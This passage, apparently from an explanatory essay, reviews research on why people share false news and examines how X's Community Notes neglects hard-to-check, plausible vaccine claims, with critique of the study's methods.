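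The result extends the link between reflection and discernment from surveys to daily life, but it is still a correlation, and ability or knowledge could explain it, as they could in the surveys. High scorers may also have friends who share better sources. Someone who decides once to follow a reliable newspaper then sees and shares better information without any further thought.

Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the same year. They linked survey answers from more than 2,300 American Twitter users to those users' posts, and found that people who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share political fake news. They argued that people share it to attack the other side, not because they fail to think. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association,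 similarly says that extreme partisans may spread clearly false claims to help their own group.

Pennycook and Rand accept that hostility to opponents contributes to sharing, and that studies linking the CRT to real sharing seem inconsistent. They suggest accounting for what people see. Suppose one user sees 10 false stories in a week and shares 2, and another sees 200 and shares 4. The second shares twice as many but is ten times as selective. A fierce partisan probably follows other partisans, so she may share more false stories partly because her feed contains more of them.

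The findings may also differ partly because the studies count different people. Preference explained only 16 percent of the false sharing in the survey experiment, where every participant judged the same headlines. Of the Facebook users in Meta's trial, 93.5 percent had shared no misinformation in the week before it began, even though Meta had deliberately included extra users who often did. If a few people do most of the sharing, their motives matter far more on a platform than in a survey, and those motives may differ from other people's.

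Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood proposed in 2023 that sharing false news is largely a habit. Likes and comments reward people for posting things that attract attention, and after enough rewards people share automatically when they see the familiar layout of a post. In the researchers' studies, with 2,476 participants, the 15 percent with the strongest sharing habits were responsible for 30 to 40 percent of the false news shared. Habitual sharers also passed on stories that went against their own politics, which is hard to explain as partisan loyalty.

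Habits save effort, so this explanation is close to the cognitive miser account and even closer to inattention, but it implies a different remedy. Reminders rely on people acting on their concern for accuracy once they think of it, and people with a strong habit may share a post before they do. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, point out that most proposed remedies focus on users, and argue for changing the feedback that platforms give.

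None of these studies shows whether people believed what they shared. Partisans may share a story they know is false, and habitual sharers may share one without deciding whether it is true.

### How Community Notes works

A platform can also attach a correction to a false post, which helps readers who lack the facts to judge it themselves. A note under the headline about nurses could say that the Senate was in recess that week.

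X, formerly Twitter, leaves these corrections to volunteers through *Community Notes*, which it launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. A volunteer writes a note explaining why a post is misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful. X shows the note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule, which X calls *bridging*, is meant to stop one political side from publishing notes against the other. If 60 liberals and no conservatives call a note helpful, it will probably stay hidden, while a note with fewer ratings from both sides may appear.

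A public note reduces a post's reposts by about 46 percent, according to research that Wack and colleagues cite. But helpful notes take an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most of the post's audience has seen it, and fewer than 14 percent of posts with a proposed note ever get a public one. Meta nevertheless announced in January 2025 that it would replace its outside fact-checking partners with such notes, the journal JMIR reported.

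Rating notes takes effort and brings volunteers little reward, since there is no public ranking of raters as there is of note writers. Volunteers can skip any note they like, and each can assume that somebody else will rate it. In the earlier rule for checking headlines, this means V (the value to the volunteer of catching a falsehood) is low, so even a modest C (the effort) may put her off.

### Which posts get a note

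Wack and colleagues predicted that volunteers would neglect claims that are hard to check, and that these claims would tend to be the plausible ones. They collected X posts from January 2024 to June 2025 that mentioned vaccines and for which someone had proposed a note calling the post misleading. Removing posts that weren't about vaccine safety left 2,250.

The researchers then showed the posts, without any notes, to 382 American adults from Prolific, who were not the volunteers who rate notes on X. Two people rated each post on five-point scales for how believable it was and how hard it would be to fact-check. The researchers used X's own records to see what had happened to the notes.

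Posts that people judged very easy to check had a public note 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for posts they judged very difficult. The lower figure is based on only about 200 judgments, roughly 10 of them about posts with a public note, but the rate fell steadily across the five levels of difficulty. The pattern held after adjustment for likes, reposts and the poster's follower count.

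People also found harder posts more believable, rating the easiest 1.7 out of 5 on average and the hardest 2.8. The next table shows how often posts had a public note, by difficulty and believability.

| | Very easy to check | Moderately to very difficult to check |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all believable | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| Moderately to very believable | 8.3% | 4.6% |

The bottom right group was also the largest, with 27 percent of all judgments. When the researchers put difficulty and believability into one model, difficulty still predicted whether a post got a note, but believability no longer did. This suggests that plausible falsehoods go uncorrected mainly because they are hard to check. If Jalbert and Wack are right that removing falsehoods reduces conspiracy beliefs only when the falsehoods are plausible, volunteers are neglecting the posts that matter most.

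Wack and colleagues then looked for the stage at which notes on hard posts fail. Volunteers had written as many notes for hard posts as for easy ones, but each extra point of difficulty was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings for a post's best note, which received 69 on average. "Helpful" ratings fell clearly, while "not helpful" ratings didn't. The researchers conclude that volunteers avoided these notes rather than disagreed over them, and call this "the laziness of the crowd".

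### Laziness, doubt or weaker notes

Wack and colleagues studied only posts for which someone had proposed a note, so the number of notes written is weaker evidence than it looks. If volunteers often gave up on hard posts before writing anything, those posts would be missing from the data, and hard posts would be more neglected than the results suggest.

If volunteers avoided hard posts simply to save effort, "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings of notes should have fallen by similar proportions as posts got harder. Based on the averages that Wack and colleagues report, each extra point of difficulty went with about 14 percent fewer "helpful" ratings but only 4 percent fewer "not helpful" ones. Another analysis, better suited to counts, gives 9 percent and 4 percent. Approval fell faster than disapproval, as we would expect if the notes on hard posts were less convincing.

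There are signs that they were. Notes on harder posts contained slightly fewer links, and raters more often complained that the notes missed key points. Wack and colleagues argue that these differences are small compared with the drop in ratings, and that writing a good note on a hard claim is itself more work. But a note may also be incomplete because the evidence is incomplete. If nobody has yet studied the claim in a post, a volunteer can't write a full rebuttal, however hard she works.

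The direction of causation is also uncertain. The researchers treat a shortage of ratings as the reason notes stay hidden, but public notes may collect more ratings because more people see them.

The measure of difficulty is also very noisy. Agreement between the two people who rated each post was 0.075, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Since noise usually weakens a link, Wack and colleagues reasonably argue that the true link between difficulty and missing notes is stronger than their estimate. When they averaged the two ratings of each post, which removes some of the noise, the link became stronger.

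That defence doesn't apply to the link between difficulty and believability, because the same person gave both ratings. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will make a post look both believable and hard to check. When the researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, the increase in believability for each point of difficulty shrank from 0.32 to 0.11. Plausible posts still seemed harder to check. The link between difficulty and missing notes grew in this comparison.

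Some notes may have failed because the post was true. To test this, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 check every post using web searches. It judged 72 percent false and 17 percent true. It rated 18 percent of the easy posts and 21 percent of the hard ones as true, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so truth probably doesn't explain the pattern. The model also took longer to check the hard posts (77 seconds on average, against 66), which suggests that people's difficulty ratings, though noisy, reflected real differences between the posts.

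Even if volunteers did avoid hard posts, we couldn't tell why. For example, a note might say that a post exaggerates the risk of heart inflammation after vaccination. One volunteer could judge the note after ten minutes of reading but doesn't feel like it. Another has read the studies, can't follow the statistics and decides not to rate the note. The first is a cognitive miser, while the second has reached the limit of her knowledge and is acting responsibly. X's records contain no rating from either volunteer, and they don't show who saw the note and skipped it.

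Wack and colleagues acknowledge that raters may doubt their ability to judge such claims. They chose vaccines partly because they expected volunteers to care enough to make an effort, and they think the neglect may be worse for duller subjects. But ordinary people can also easily lack the knowledge to judge claims about vaccines. A volunteer might find a misleading claim about a football transfer dull but still be able to check it.

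More effort might help, since the workers in Resnick and colleagues' experiment judged articles better when they had to search for evidence. But those workers were paid, so they may have been more diligent than X's volunteers.

Wack and colleagues suggest giving volunteers more status for rating notes on difficult claims, or sending neglected claims to professional fact-checkers. Extra status would encourage volunteers who skip these notes to avoid the effort of reading, but it might tempt those who can't follow the statistics to guess. X could find out which kind of volunteer is more common by offering the extra status to a random half of its raters. If that half rated more notes on hard claims than the other half, and their ratings agreed with those of professionals, most of them had been avoiding the effort. If they rated more notes but agreed with the professionals no better than chance,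 they had been skipping claims they couldn't judge.
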